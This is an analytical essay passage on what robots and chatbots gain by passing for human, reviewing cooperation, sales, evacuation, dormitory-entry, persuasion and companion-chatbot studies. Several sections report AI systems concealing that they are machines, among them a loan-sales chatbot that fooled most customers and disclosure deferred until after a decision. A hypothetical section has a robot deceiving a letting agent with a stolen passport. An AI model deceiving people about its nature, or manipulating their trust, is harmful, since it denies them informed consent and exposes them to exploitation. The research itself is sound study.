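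According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, people who watch an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". This habit works well enough with people, because somebody who can explain how to make an omelette can usually crack an egg. It can fail with a chatbot, which may explain the recipe better than most cooks but have no means of handling an egg.

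The capability version has a more basic problem. Even if a robot passed an unrestricted test, its abilities would not come from passing. If its owner took off the face and skin, it could still repair the gearbox. Passing would be good evidence that the robot had the ability, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive.

Imitating a human can even make a machine less capable, as in Turing's example of a machine that does a sum slowly and gets it wrong. For most physical work, a robot can do more if it looks like a robot. A robot passing for a warehouse worker would have to act tired, stop for lunch and leave the heaviest boxes to somebody else.

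But these restrictions apply only to what people can see. A robot in a car park could memorise every number plate while appearing to look for its keys. It could also be more patient than any person, which an observer might mistake for politeness. A machine that passes for human loses only the advantages that people would notice, and it may gain something from being treated as a person.

### The access version

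If a robot walked into an office building on its own, a receptionist who saw that it was a machine might refuse to let it past the desk, send a guard to follow it, charge its owner a delivery fee, or call someone to report it. Unlike a wall or a lock, these responses depend on the receptionist recognising the robot as a robot, so a good enough disguise would prevent all of them.

The disguise would not make the robot welcome everywhere. Receptionists also turn people away, and guards follow human strangers. What the robot gains is the difference between how people treat a human stranger and how they treat a machine:

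access premium = (how often people agree when they think a human is asking) − (how often they agree when they know a machine is asking)

If 60 receptionists in 100 would let an unknown man in to use the toilet and 20 would let a robot go past the desk, passing for human would raise the robot's chance of getting in by 40 percentage points. Passing for human can also lower that chance, since nurses might let a delivery robot with the hospital's logo onto a ward where they would stop a strange man. The effect has to be measured separately for each kind of request, and researchers have measured it for only a few, nearly all made by software without a body.

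### Cooperation with bots that people believed were human

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured what is lost when a machine discloses that it is not human. Google had recently shown Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked tables in a voice full of "ums" and "ahs", and critics had demanded that such machines identify themselves.

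They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defections later, so cooperating can earn a player more points overall.

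The researchers recruited 698 people through MTurk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and each played at least 50 rounds with one partner. The partner was a human for 350 participants and a bot for 348. The researchers then told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to others:

| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
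| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

This design separates the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of the participant's beliefs about the partner. The bots chose their moves with a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes long runs of defection.

Across both labels, human and bot, participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans. The difference arose mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the 50 rounds, while the bots kept it steady. The label had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. People cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot, whether or not it was one, and cooperation fell by about ten percentage points when a bot revealed itself. A bot that people took for human therefore did better than a real human, but one they knew to be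 a bot did worse until near the end, when cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

The penalty was not clear in the opening move, but it appeared in the second and third rounds, even among participants whose partners had made equally cooperative moves. People were therefore reacting differently to the same behaviour. Fifty rounds of experience did not remove the penalty. The researchers also told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. This advice made essentially no difference.

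The penalty may have been partly self-reinforcing. S++ starts with a target payoff equal to what two cooperators get, and lowers the target when its partner defects. The lower the target falls, the less likely S++ is to try for mutual cooperation again. The target fell further in bots that participants knew were bots, so participants' initial reluctance to cooperate probably made the bots less cooperative, which gave participants more reason not to cooperate. A different algorithm might have faced a smaller penalty.

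The bots in this experiment did not have to imitate anyone, because the researchers told participants that their partner was human. The experiment measures what a bot gains when people believe it is human, but it doesn't show whether a robot could pass for human in person.

The deceived participants probably did better than they would have if they had known the truth, since people who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 among those who played with bots. This case counts against treating passing purely as a threat. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine can't ask somebody's permission to pass for human, because the question would give it away. People would have to agree in advance to a policy of letting machines deceive them in some situations, and the researchers leave open whether anyone should.

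### Loan sales by telephone

A sales experiment in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) found a much larger premium. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from either a human or a chatbot. According to *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, Leeuwis's account for a marketing website, the customers were reliable borrowers near the end of a twelve-month loan. The caller offered them a renewal with a special promotion that lasted 24 hours.

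Two of the six kinds of caller were human staff, one group from the best-performing fifth of the call centre and the other from the worst-performing fifth. The other four were the same chatbot, with a female voice, and differed only in whether and when it said it was a machine. It said so at the start of the call, after the customer had decided, at the very end, or never.

When the chatbot never disclosed that it was a machine, it sold as well as the best staff and four times as well as the worst. When it disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by 79.7 per cent, so about twenty customers bought for every hundred who would have bought without the disclosure. That put its sales roughly level with those of the worst staff.

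Leeuwis reports that more than 56 per cent of customers hung up after an early disclosure. The hang-ups alone would have cut sales by about 56 per cent, but sales fell by 80 per cent, so the customers who stayed on the line must also have bought less than half as often as usual. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the chatbot was equally competent in every version. In the Fox School of Business's *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo adds that some were openly rude.

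Leeuwis reports that 97 per cent of customers did not realise they were talking to a machine. Like the visitors to the Austrian café, these customers had no reason to wonder whether they were, and the call followed a tight structure that left the chatbot few chances to make mistakes.

Customers may have good reason to hang up on machines. A machine can make a million calls for almost nothing, so somebody who hangs up on machines as a rule saves a lot of time and avoids some bad loans. The researchers lean towards blaming the lost sales on prejudice, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra customers who renewed with the disguised chatbot were glad of it later. If they were not, the disguise kept them from using a rough but useful way to protect themselves.

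The timing of the disclosure affected sales a good deal. When the chatbot identified itself as a machine only after the customer had decided whether to buy, it sold almost as well as the best staff. A company could follow that script and claim to have told every customer about the chatbot, although they would find out too late for it to affect their decision.

### Do the effects hold up?

Both experiments are old for this subject. The cooperation data date from December 2017 and January 2018, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. Newer work suggests that machines still gain more access by passing for human, but the advantage varies greatly and sometimes disappears.

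The closest thing to a replication of the sales experiment is a Chinese study, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026). YunYou Freight, a truck-sharing company, used a voice chatbot to call 11,000 drivers about loads they might carry. When the chatbot identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, the drivers' response rate fell by about 11 per cent. Drivers were more likely to hang up, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*.

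The figures of 11 and 80 per cent are far apart, but they measure different things, and responding to a call is a smaller step than renewing a loan. The requests also differ, since a dispatcher may be offering a driver paid work, while a salesman is asking a borrower to spend money. People probably care less about who is calling when the call is plainly useful to them, though neither experiment tested this directly.

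Xu and colleagues also tried making the chatbot sound more human with interjections and filler words such as "um". This improved response rates, the length of conversations and drivers' interest in taking the order by 5.6 to 26.9 per cent, depending on the measure. It also reduced the damage from disclosure, with drivers responding better to the more human-sounding chatbot even after hearing that it was a machine. So a company can get some of the benefit of human likeness without deceiving anybody.

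In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied cooperation by having 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and were told that their opponent was an AI chatbot. Each person played seven games, and after every round there was an 80 per cent chance that the game would continue. Only some could type messages to their opponent.

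Participants who could not chat with the AI cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round raised it only to 85. People who chatted before every round with a human opponent cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who did so with the AI. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance and faded in the later games, but there was no sign that people cooperated less with the AI because it was a machine.

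This doesn't overturn the earlier finding. Nobody in the newer experiment believed that the AI was human, so we can't use it to work out how much cooperation a machine gains by passing for human. GPT-5.2 also behaved better than people do. It nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, which would make any partner popular. But the experiment shows that an openly artificial partner can win as much cooperation as a human one if it can talk and keeps its word, which limits how much a disguise could add in that situation.

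Against a human, the participants' most common strategy was tit-for-tat, used by an estimated 40 per cent, in which a player copies the opponent's last move and so punishes a defection at once. Against the AI, the estimate for tit-for-tat was zero. The most common strategy was to cooperate whatever the opponent did, which an estimated 40 per cent used, compared with 15 per cent against a human. Defections were so rare that it's hard to be sure what these people would have done after one. If the estimates are right, people were less guarded with a machine they recognised than with another person, and a machine that had learned to exploit this would do better if it didn't pass for human.

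Other experiments still find that people cooperate less when they know they are facing an AI. Anwar and Georgalos cite three from 2025, along with a 2021 experiment that helps explain why. In the 2021 experiment, people expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. On that account, a disguise increases cooperation by making people feel guiltier about exploiting the machine, not by making them trust it more.

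*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cooperate differently when only their opponent's label changes. Thirty people each played 50 rounds against an opponent labelled a human, 50 against one labelled a rule-following program and 50 against one labelled a language model. The same language model played all three. Most measures of cooperation changed with the label. With only thirty people, the experiment is better evidence that the label affects cooperation than of the size of the effect.

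Outside games, the results are mixed. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that fundraising letters written by an AI raised donations about as much as letters written by people, but the benefit disappeared once readers learned that an AI had been involved, even if it had only edited the letter. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports the opposite effect for adverts, which consumers responded to better when they knew that ChatGPT had helped. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people disclosed more about themselves to a chatbot introduced as human, although the effects were modest and some of those people suspected that it was a bot.

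Field evidence on disguised machines may become harder to collect. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested two AI sales agents on real shopping sites, and both identified themselves as AI in their greeting, in line with a Californian law and the European Union's AI Act. Such an experiment can't measure what the agents would have gained by passing for human. The best figure for a disguised seller may therefore remain the one from 2019. That figure is probably too high for people who now talk to chatbots every week, since Luo and colleagues found that the penalty for disclosure was smaller among customers with experience of AI.

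None of these experiments involved a body, and nobody has the data to say whether a human face would increase or reduce the advantage of passing for human. It might increase it, because shutting a door on somebody is harder than hanging up, and the echoborg studies suggest that people rarely suspect a machine behind a human face. But people may also be warier of a stranger on the doorstep than of a voice on the telephone, which might reduce the advantage.

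### Human shape is not human likeness

Some of the benefits people expect from a humanlike robot come from its shape alone. Stairs, door handles, ladders and driving seats fit human bodies, and tools fit human hands. A robot with legs, arms and fingers of about the right size could use all of these without alterations to the building. A bare metal humanoid already has the right shape, and covering it in silicone skin would not help it climb stairs. It needs better software and hands to make full use of its shape.

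For many jobs, the robot does not need a human shape either. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* describes the Packbot, a remote-controlled military robot from Brooks' company iRobot that runs on tracks like a small tank. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Packbots opened doors inside the wrecked reactor buildings, climbed staircases covered in rubble, and pointed their cameras at gauges so that workers outside could read them.

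Resembling a human helps a robot only where the job depends on how people respond to it. We can test whether a job does by imagining the same robot with a bare metal head. A robot that unloads a dishwasher would work just as well. One that a company uses to flatter customers into buying a car might do worse, and one that a thief uses to follow employees through a locked door would fail. Only the thief's robot has to pass for human. The truck-driver experiment suggests that the car showroom might do well with a friendly face that everyone knows is artificial.

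This matters when companies explain why they want robots to look like people. "The world is built for humans" is a good reason to give a robot legs and hands, but not to add features such as eyelashes that only make it look human.

### Renting a flat

Suppose a robot that can pass for human in person tries to rent a flat for itself, with no person behind it. The details vary by country, but an ordinary letting involves six steps.

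| Step | What stands in the way | Does seeming human help? |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | A letting agent, who would probably turn away a machine that arrived alone | Yes, for as long as the viewing lasts |
| Conversation | Questions about work, pets and the reason for moving | Yes, though a voice is enough on the telephone |
| Identity papers | A photograph to match, and a document that the authorities have really issued | Partly: it helps with the photograph but not with the document |
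| Credit record | A database with years of borrowing and repayment under one name | No |
| Signature | A contract that needs somebody who can legally owe rent | No |
| Payment | A bank account with enough money in it | No |

The robot could get through the viewing and the conversation just by seeming human. It would have to climb the stairs, look into the cupboards and chat about its job for twenty minutes, which no android today can do. A chatbot could already manage much of the conversation by text. But the robot would also have to invent an employer, and seeming human would not help it if the agent rang that employer to check.

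The disguise starts to fail when the agent checks the robot's identity papers. The agent compares the face with the photograph, so the robot has to look like the person on the document, not just like a human. The document also has to be genuine, and a robot has no birth certificate on record to support one. It could use a forgery, or copy a real person's face and carry that person's stolen passport. With the stolen passport, it might also pass the remaining checks, but only because they would examine the victim's history. A human thief who looked like the victim could do the same.

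Looking human doesn't affect the credit check, because the agent types in a name and a date of birth. A machine can physically sign by holding a pen or clicking a button, but a robot isn't a legal person, so a landlord who wanted to sue for unpaid rent would have nobody to sue. If the robot signs on behalf of a real person who has agreed to it, that person is the tenant. Software with access to an account can already pay the rent without a body.

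Seeming human gets the robot through two of the six steps and half of another. A person could supply the rest by lending it a name, a credit record and an account, but that person could usually go to the viewing too, so the android would save them only an afternoon. It would mainly be useful to someone who wanted to rent fifty flats at once under fifty names, or who didn't want any witness to see their face.

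A robot that passes for human could rent a room in an informal sublet. The tenant advertises a spare room, meets whoever turns up, likes the look of them and takes a month's rent in cash. No papers, database or bank are involved, so a robot with the cash would only have to convince a person who looks at it and talks to it. People make the same kind of check when they hold a door open, mind a stranger's bag, or let a man in overalls look at the boiler. Passing for human would help most in small, informal dealings like these, where people rely on their own judgement because checking documents would be absurd, and least where institutions have already stopped trusting appearances, usually because human fraudsters deceived them.

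Documents and databases are not a complete defence, because somebody has to issue the documents. If a clerk issues papers after meeting an applicant and hearing their story, a machine that deceives the clerk will pass every later check that depends on those papers, however good the database is.

### Access without the ability to match

Passing for human seems to help the machine, or whoever runs it, but it also creates a problem for everybody nearby. People give someone access partly because they assume that person has ordinary human abilities.

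Brooks writes that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". His Roomba vacuum cleaner is a flat disk with a handle. Its shape correctly suggests that it can clean floors and be picked up, but can't climb stairs or wash windows, so buyers know roughly what they are getting. He advises designers to build robots that do what their appearance suggests, or slightly more.

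By that standard, a robot that passes for human is the hardest to design, because it looks able to do everything an ordinary adult can. Brooks worries mainly about disappointed customers, but he also notes that an exaggerated appearance may attract investors, who expect the abilities to follow later. A company can therefore have a reason to make a robot look more capable than it is. With an android, people could be hurt by relying on abilities it doesn't have. A woman on a ladder might take the android below for a man and ask it to hold the ladder steady. A father might ask one on the next bench to watch his toddler for a minute. They wouldn't ask a robot that looked incapable of helping, and if they knew they were talking to a machine, they would at least wonder whether it could do the job.

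The capability version of the argument is dangerously wrong here. Passing for human in a short meeting does not give a machine human abilities, but it leads people to act as though the machine had them, and so to give it access it is not competent to use.

Brooks describes a real case in which people lost a kind of control they take for granted with one another. Driverless cars in San Francisco and Austin sometimes drove into the scene of a fire and stopped, occasionally on top of the hoses. When a human driver does that, firefighters shout at him and he moves, but they could not talk to these cars or push them out of the way. They could at least see that the cars were empty. If an android were at the wheel, a firefighter might lose time shouting at it and waiting for a reaction before realizing that the driver was a machine.

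A more capable robot would understand the firefighter and move. Developers can close this gap between appearance and ability by improving the robot or, far more easily, by making it look less human.

The ethicist Deborah Johnson argues in *What Should We Make of Humanoid Robots?* that it is misleading to treat realistic humanlike robots as inevitable, as public discussion often does, because social factors influence which technologies get built. She argues that public reaction has stopped or changed the course of human cloning, biological weapons, genetically modified food and nuclear power. She adds that films and news coverage shape that reaction, so people should be sceptical about how the media are preparing them for humanlike robots.

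Her examples favour her argument a little too much. A nuclear power station is large and needs a licence, so opponents know where to find it and whom to lobby. A small company can build an android in a workshop, and a ban in one country would not stop a company in another. But XPeng's move to a plainer robot is some evidence for her view, since no law required it.

Johnson's case is stronger than she makes it, because a robot can have a human shape without passing for human. Robots don't need convincing human faces to climb stairs or use tools, so people who want useful robots don't have to accept lifelike ones. A hotel that wants its bags carried upstairs can buy a robot with legs and hands. If it also pays for a lifelike face, the extra money goes toward making guests mistake the robot for a person.

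## Do people trust human-like robots too much?

People often obey robots that they have good reason to doubt, but the best evidence for this comes from robots that nobody could mistake for a person. In those experiments, a sign or an apparent job seemed to be enough to persuade people, even without a human face. Human likeness also raises trust, by a small to moderate amount according to reviews of the research. Hardly anyone has studied trust in robots that people believed were human.

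### How much trust is too much?

Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Relying on it too little also does harm. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, illustrate both with a home robot that reminds people to take their medicine. Someone who doubts the robot may miss a dose, while someone with dementia who obeys every reminder may overdose if a fault makes the robot repeat one.

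Suppose a robot gives good advice nine times in ten, and its owner can't tell which advice is bad. It might seem that she should follow it nine times in ten. But if she picks those times at random, she will choose rightly only 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), whereas if she always follows it, she will be right 90 per cent of the time. So always obeying a machine is not over-trust in itself. It depends on what the mistakes cost. She should follow the robot only if

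reliability > cost of following bad advice ÷ (cost of following bad advice + cost of ignoring good advice)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent and she should obey. If following bad advice is twenty times as bad as ignoring good advice, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 per cent, and this robot isn't reliable enough. Visible faults should lower her estimate of its reliability. Two well-known experiments tested whether people respond to such faults.

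### Obeying a faulty robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues simulated a fire for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), and Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs over it.

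All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 it had just guided badly. But 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of following as low as about 80 per cent, so the robot's earlier mistakes could have made some people less likely to follow it without the experiment detecting this.

The volunteers also had some reason to follow the robot. The corridor was full of smoke, and a robot that had got lost on the way to a conference room might still know where the fire exits were. People's behaviour in the researchers' smaller follow-up tests is harder to excuse. In some, an experimenter had told the volunteers that the robot was broken, and in others it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Most people sent towards the dark room did not leave by the safe route they knew. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 people in all the tests left through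 the marked exit.

Georgia Tech reports that people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes in earlier computer simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure to people under time pressure. If so, people may be worst at judging a robot when misjudging it is most dangerous.

The same obedience can be useful when the robot is right. People leaving a building often ignore a nearby exit and head for the entrance they know. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning their 112 participants, and about 95 per cent followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit. People would lose this benefit if the robot made them all sceptical of it.

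Salem and colleagues tested obedience in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each of 40 participants arrived to have lunch with a friend, but the friend was out and a robot received them. The robot worked properly with some participants, but with others it carried out the wrong instruction and sometimes drove the wrong way. It then asked each participant to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, for which it supplied the password.

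Twenty-seven of the 40 participants poured the juice. According to *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), people rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but its faults did not substantially affect whether they did what it asked. Their compliance did depend on the kind of request, including whether they could undo the result.

Their explanations suggest that obeying a robot is different from trusting it. Twenty-six participants said they were just following instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and a few compared it to Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience to authority. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have trusted the university rather than the robot. That would be sensible, since an ethics board would be unlikely to approve anything dangerous. A swindler's robot would not have a university behind it, but the swindler could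 falsely claim that it did.

### A robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people only afterwards that they had been in an experiment. Over several evenings in 2016, they put a small mechanical robot by the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator made it ask passers-by, in a synthetic voice, to let it in or out. Signs at the doors warned residents against letting strangers in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in this way. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub.

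| What the robot asked for | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To be let out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To be let in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To be let in with a delivery | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people on their own refused the plain robot, which suggests that people don't trust every machine that talks to them. Cookies raised its success with them from 19 to 76 per cent by giving it an apparent purpose, and they cost far less than a silicone face. Nearly everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies, whereas many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for.

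People often fail to keep other people out, too. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. But that was in 1999, before airport security became stricter, and airports differ from dormitories, so the result is weak evidence of how a robot that passed for a student would have done.

The researchers counted every successful entry as over-trust, which they define as believing that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. Some helpers probably didn't believe this, although letting the robot in exposed the building to the same risk either way. One student let it in only so she could share a video of it. In another group, someone asked the robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card for the door. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

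Participants mentioned the possibility of a bomb in 15 of the 72 trials, and in 13 of those they helped the robot anyway. In the other trials, they helped about half the time. This difference could be due to chance, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. Interviewers asked people who helped what concerns they had had, but asked people who refused why they had refused, and the first question seems more likely to bring out a fear the person had dismissed. Even so, 13 individuals or groups opened the door and thought of a bomb, either at the time or soon after. Booth and colleagues suggest that they assumed someone else would deal with it.

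Believing that the robot was autonomous made no significant difference to whether people helped it, but those who thought a person was controlling it were more likely to talk to it (61 against 33 per cent). Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015), in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, likewise found no effect of apparent autonomy or body type on whether people obeyed a robot that told them to continue a tedious task. About half carried on even after saying that they wanted to stop. How much authority they thought the robot had seemed to matter more.

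### Does human likeness increase trust?

Several meta-analyses have pooled the many small experiments on this question. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.3 moderate, and a correlation of that size would leave more than nine-tenths of the variation in trust unexplained.

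Other estimates are lower. Xu et al. (2023), not the team that studied truck drivers, found that social cues in robots generally had small effects, although facial and movement cues had medium to large effects on trust and on the sense that somebody was there. For text chatbots, a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, cited in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026), found a small positive effect on people's social responses, including trust, attitudes and behaviour. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes a handful of recent experiments with mixed results. In one, warmth led to more trust than competence did when the chatbot was human-like, and the reverse was true when it was machine-like.

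The differences between settings matter for androids. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao found that human likeness was more closely linked to trust in agents without a body than in physical robots, and in remote interaction than face to face. Perhaps someone standing next to a robot can also judge it by other things, such as its size and how well it moves. The link was also stronger when the machine acted as a servant than as a colleague, which is a little worrying for household robots.

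We can't assume these averages apply to a robot that passes for human, because such experiments have rarely included very human-like robots. Trust might keep rising as robots become more human-like, level off, or dip and then recover. A dip is plausible, since *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) found a large negative reaction to human-looking artificial figures, averaging about one standard deviation. But the meta-analysis pooled reactions such as eeriness and dislike, and people can dislike a machine and still follow its instructions.

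Extra trust becomes over-trust only if the robot doesn't deserve it. A clearer face or voice may simply help people understand a robot that works well. The worrying cases are robots that are human-like but unreliable. Salem and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a humanoid sometimes made inappropriate gestures. The errors made it less predictable, yet people found it more human-like and more likeable. Booth and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people expected a driverless car to perform better as it gained more human-like features.

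Studies comparing how people treat machines and humans are more directly relevant to robots that pass for human. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a person who did the task equally well. It found no significant difference in trust. The evidence for no difference was strong for what people did, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty, but ambiguous for what they said. People were less generous to machines, and showed less guilt and other moral concern towards them.

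If that holds for robots, passing for human would add little trust on average, because people already trust a machine about as much as a person who performs equally well. It would mainly make people kinder to the robot, which fits the older prisoner's dilemma experiments, where people cooperated less with openly artificial partners. A human face may therefore help a robot more when it asks for favours than when it gives advice, and the usual fear that it would make people believe whatever the robot told them seems partly misplaced.

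### Persuasion, with and without a body

Software can already out-argue people, even without a body. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that AI out-persuaded debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A robot with such a model and a loudspeaker could be persuasive even if it didn't look human.

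Having a physical body seems to increase a robot's influence on people. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, reviews evidence that people comply more with physical robots than with characters on a screen. People also give physical robots more personal space and feel sorrier for them when they seem distressed. One robot kept people helping it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script matched to their cultural background. Another persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets". Boxie, an MIT robot described as "adorable and unthreatening" in a passage the paper quotes, also got people to reveal a great deal about themselves.

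A human-like body can also mislead people in ways that a screen can't. When a robot closes its eyes, people may feel unobserved because they assume it sees through its eyes as a person does, but it might still be recording through a camera in its chest. A robot could also press a leaflet or a product into somebody's hand and be physically unable to take it back. Berzuk and colleagues imagine a sales robot that reads a customer's face with high-speed cameras while searching everything the customer has ever posted online, with no outward sign that it is doing either.

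The sales robot is hypothetical, and Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often stage demonstrations of manipulative robots to exaggerate the effect. The robots that did influence people used simple tricks, unlike the persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments. A first-rate persuader in a convincing body would probably be more persuasive than either alone when making a request face to face, because refusing in person is awkward. It is less clear that a body would add anything to an argument, which people can judge just as well on paper.

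### Attachment and consent

Attachment can build for months, much longer than the ten minutes that persuasion may take. Psychologists call an emotional bond "parasocial" when its object, such as a film character, can't return it. In 2023, after legal action against its maker, the companion chatbot Replika stopped having erotic conversations with its users. Berzuk and colleagues report that the outcry was so severe that the company posted information about suicide prevention. It eventually restored the feature for people whose "relationships" predated the change.

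Replika had no body, and its users' attachment didn't depend on mistaking it for a person, because they had signed up for an AI companion. The episode also shows that a company can change a companion's behaviour for all its users at once, a risk that human relationships don't carry in the same form. If an android neighbour's maker changed his behaviour, a friend who believed he was human might think he had come to dislike her or fallen ill.

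Bonds with human-like machines may also have real benefits, so they should not all be counted as harms. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that parasocial bonds can improve people's sense of well-being. Ferrario and colleagues report studies in which human-like chatbots gave users a sense of social connection, and mention arguments that such chatbots can support people's independence or recovery from trauma. For a lonely person, company at three in the morning might be worth having even if the companion feels nothing.

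It is harder to say whether a companion robot helps people return to human company or replaces it. Berzuk and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with a small humanoid robot called NAO and made more eye contact with it than with his teacher in class. The researchers hoped that such robots could help autistic children to interact, but they also warned of "permanent attachment" and a preference for robots over people. Such a short experiment with one child can't establish either outcome.

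Companies have reasons to encourage dependence. Ferrario and colleagues point out that human-like design can help developers keep users engaged, while users and public institutions bear the harm. Parasocial bonds have also led people to buy things on impulse. Fondness may also make people slower to switch off a robot, even a malfunctioning one. Ferrario and colleagues found only 22 works on the ethics of human-like chatbots that met their criteria. Most focused on risks, and few linked those risks to measured effects on users.

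Berzuk and colleagues doubt that telling people about the risks and letting them decide works, because consent requires people both to understand what a robot may do to their feelings and to be able to act on that understanding. People grieve for film characters even though they know the characters don't exist. Even infants respond to faces and lifelike movement as signs of a social being, so a warning in a user agreement may do little to counteract that response.

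This argument goes too far if it means that informed adults can't choose. Thirteen of the 16 people who met the plain Harvard robot alone did not let it in, and a reader who cries over a novel has still consented to reading it. But those people spent less than an evening with a stranger's robot, and a novel doesn't adapt to keep someone reading. The argument is more convincing for a robot companion that someone lives with for years, and for children, who have told robots secrets they would not tell an adult.

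People can't give informed consent to a relationship with a robot they believe is human. A widow, for example, can't weigh the risks of befriending a machine if she thinks it is the new neighbour. Telling her after six months would be too late, because she would already have befriended it, much like telling a borrower only at the end of a sales call that the caller was a machine.

### Trusting a robot that seems to be a person

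In nearly all this research, people knew they were dealing with a robot or a chatbot. The main exceptions are the studies of undisclosed bots and the echoborg study, in which people blamed a chatbot's odd conversation on acting, shyness or autism. The results don't carry over directly to a robot that passes for human, because people trust machines and other people for different reasons.

Alan Wagner, one of the researchers behind the staged fire, told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe robots know more than they really do and never make mistakes. A robot that passed for human would not benefit from that belief. In a smoky corridor, fewer people might follow a robot that looked like a stranger in ordinary clothes than one labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", though just as many might follow it if it wore a firefighter's uniform.

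A robot that passed for human would gain the trust that people give one another. Part of that trust rests on shared danger, because a person who leads others towards a fire can also be burned. Berzuk and colleagues note that people expect mutual vulnerability from anyone they deal with, and that a social robot doesn't have it. The robot would seem to be risking its life alongside everyone else, when only its owner's money was at risk.

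Mistakes by a robot that passes for human might also go uncorrected for longer. Somebody who sees an obvious robot walk into the wrong room can suspect a fault and call its owner, but if they took it for a man, they would probably think he was tired. Still, the volunteers in the smoke and the lunch guests in Hertfordshire could have suspected a fault, and most obeyed the robots anyway, so recognising a robot may protect people less than one would hope.

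A comparison with a human guide would help. In the staged fire, researchers could have had a person get lost on the way to the conference room and then point to the back exit. If everyone had followed that person too, the result would reflect how people behave in emergencies rather than how they treat robots. An actor could also stand in for a perfect android, as the woman with the earpiece did in the echoborg study.

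### Doubting real people

Convincing machines might also make people trust one another less. Jones and Bergen's judges and many participants in the Actroid experiment mistook real humans for machines. But the researchers had led both groups to expect a machine, so the results don't show that people in general have become more suspicious.

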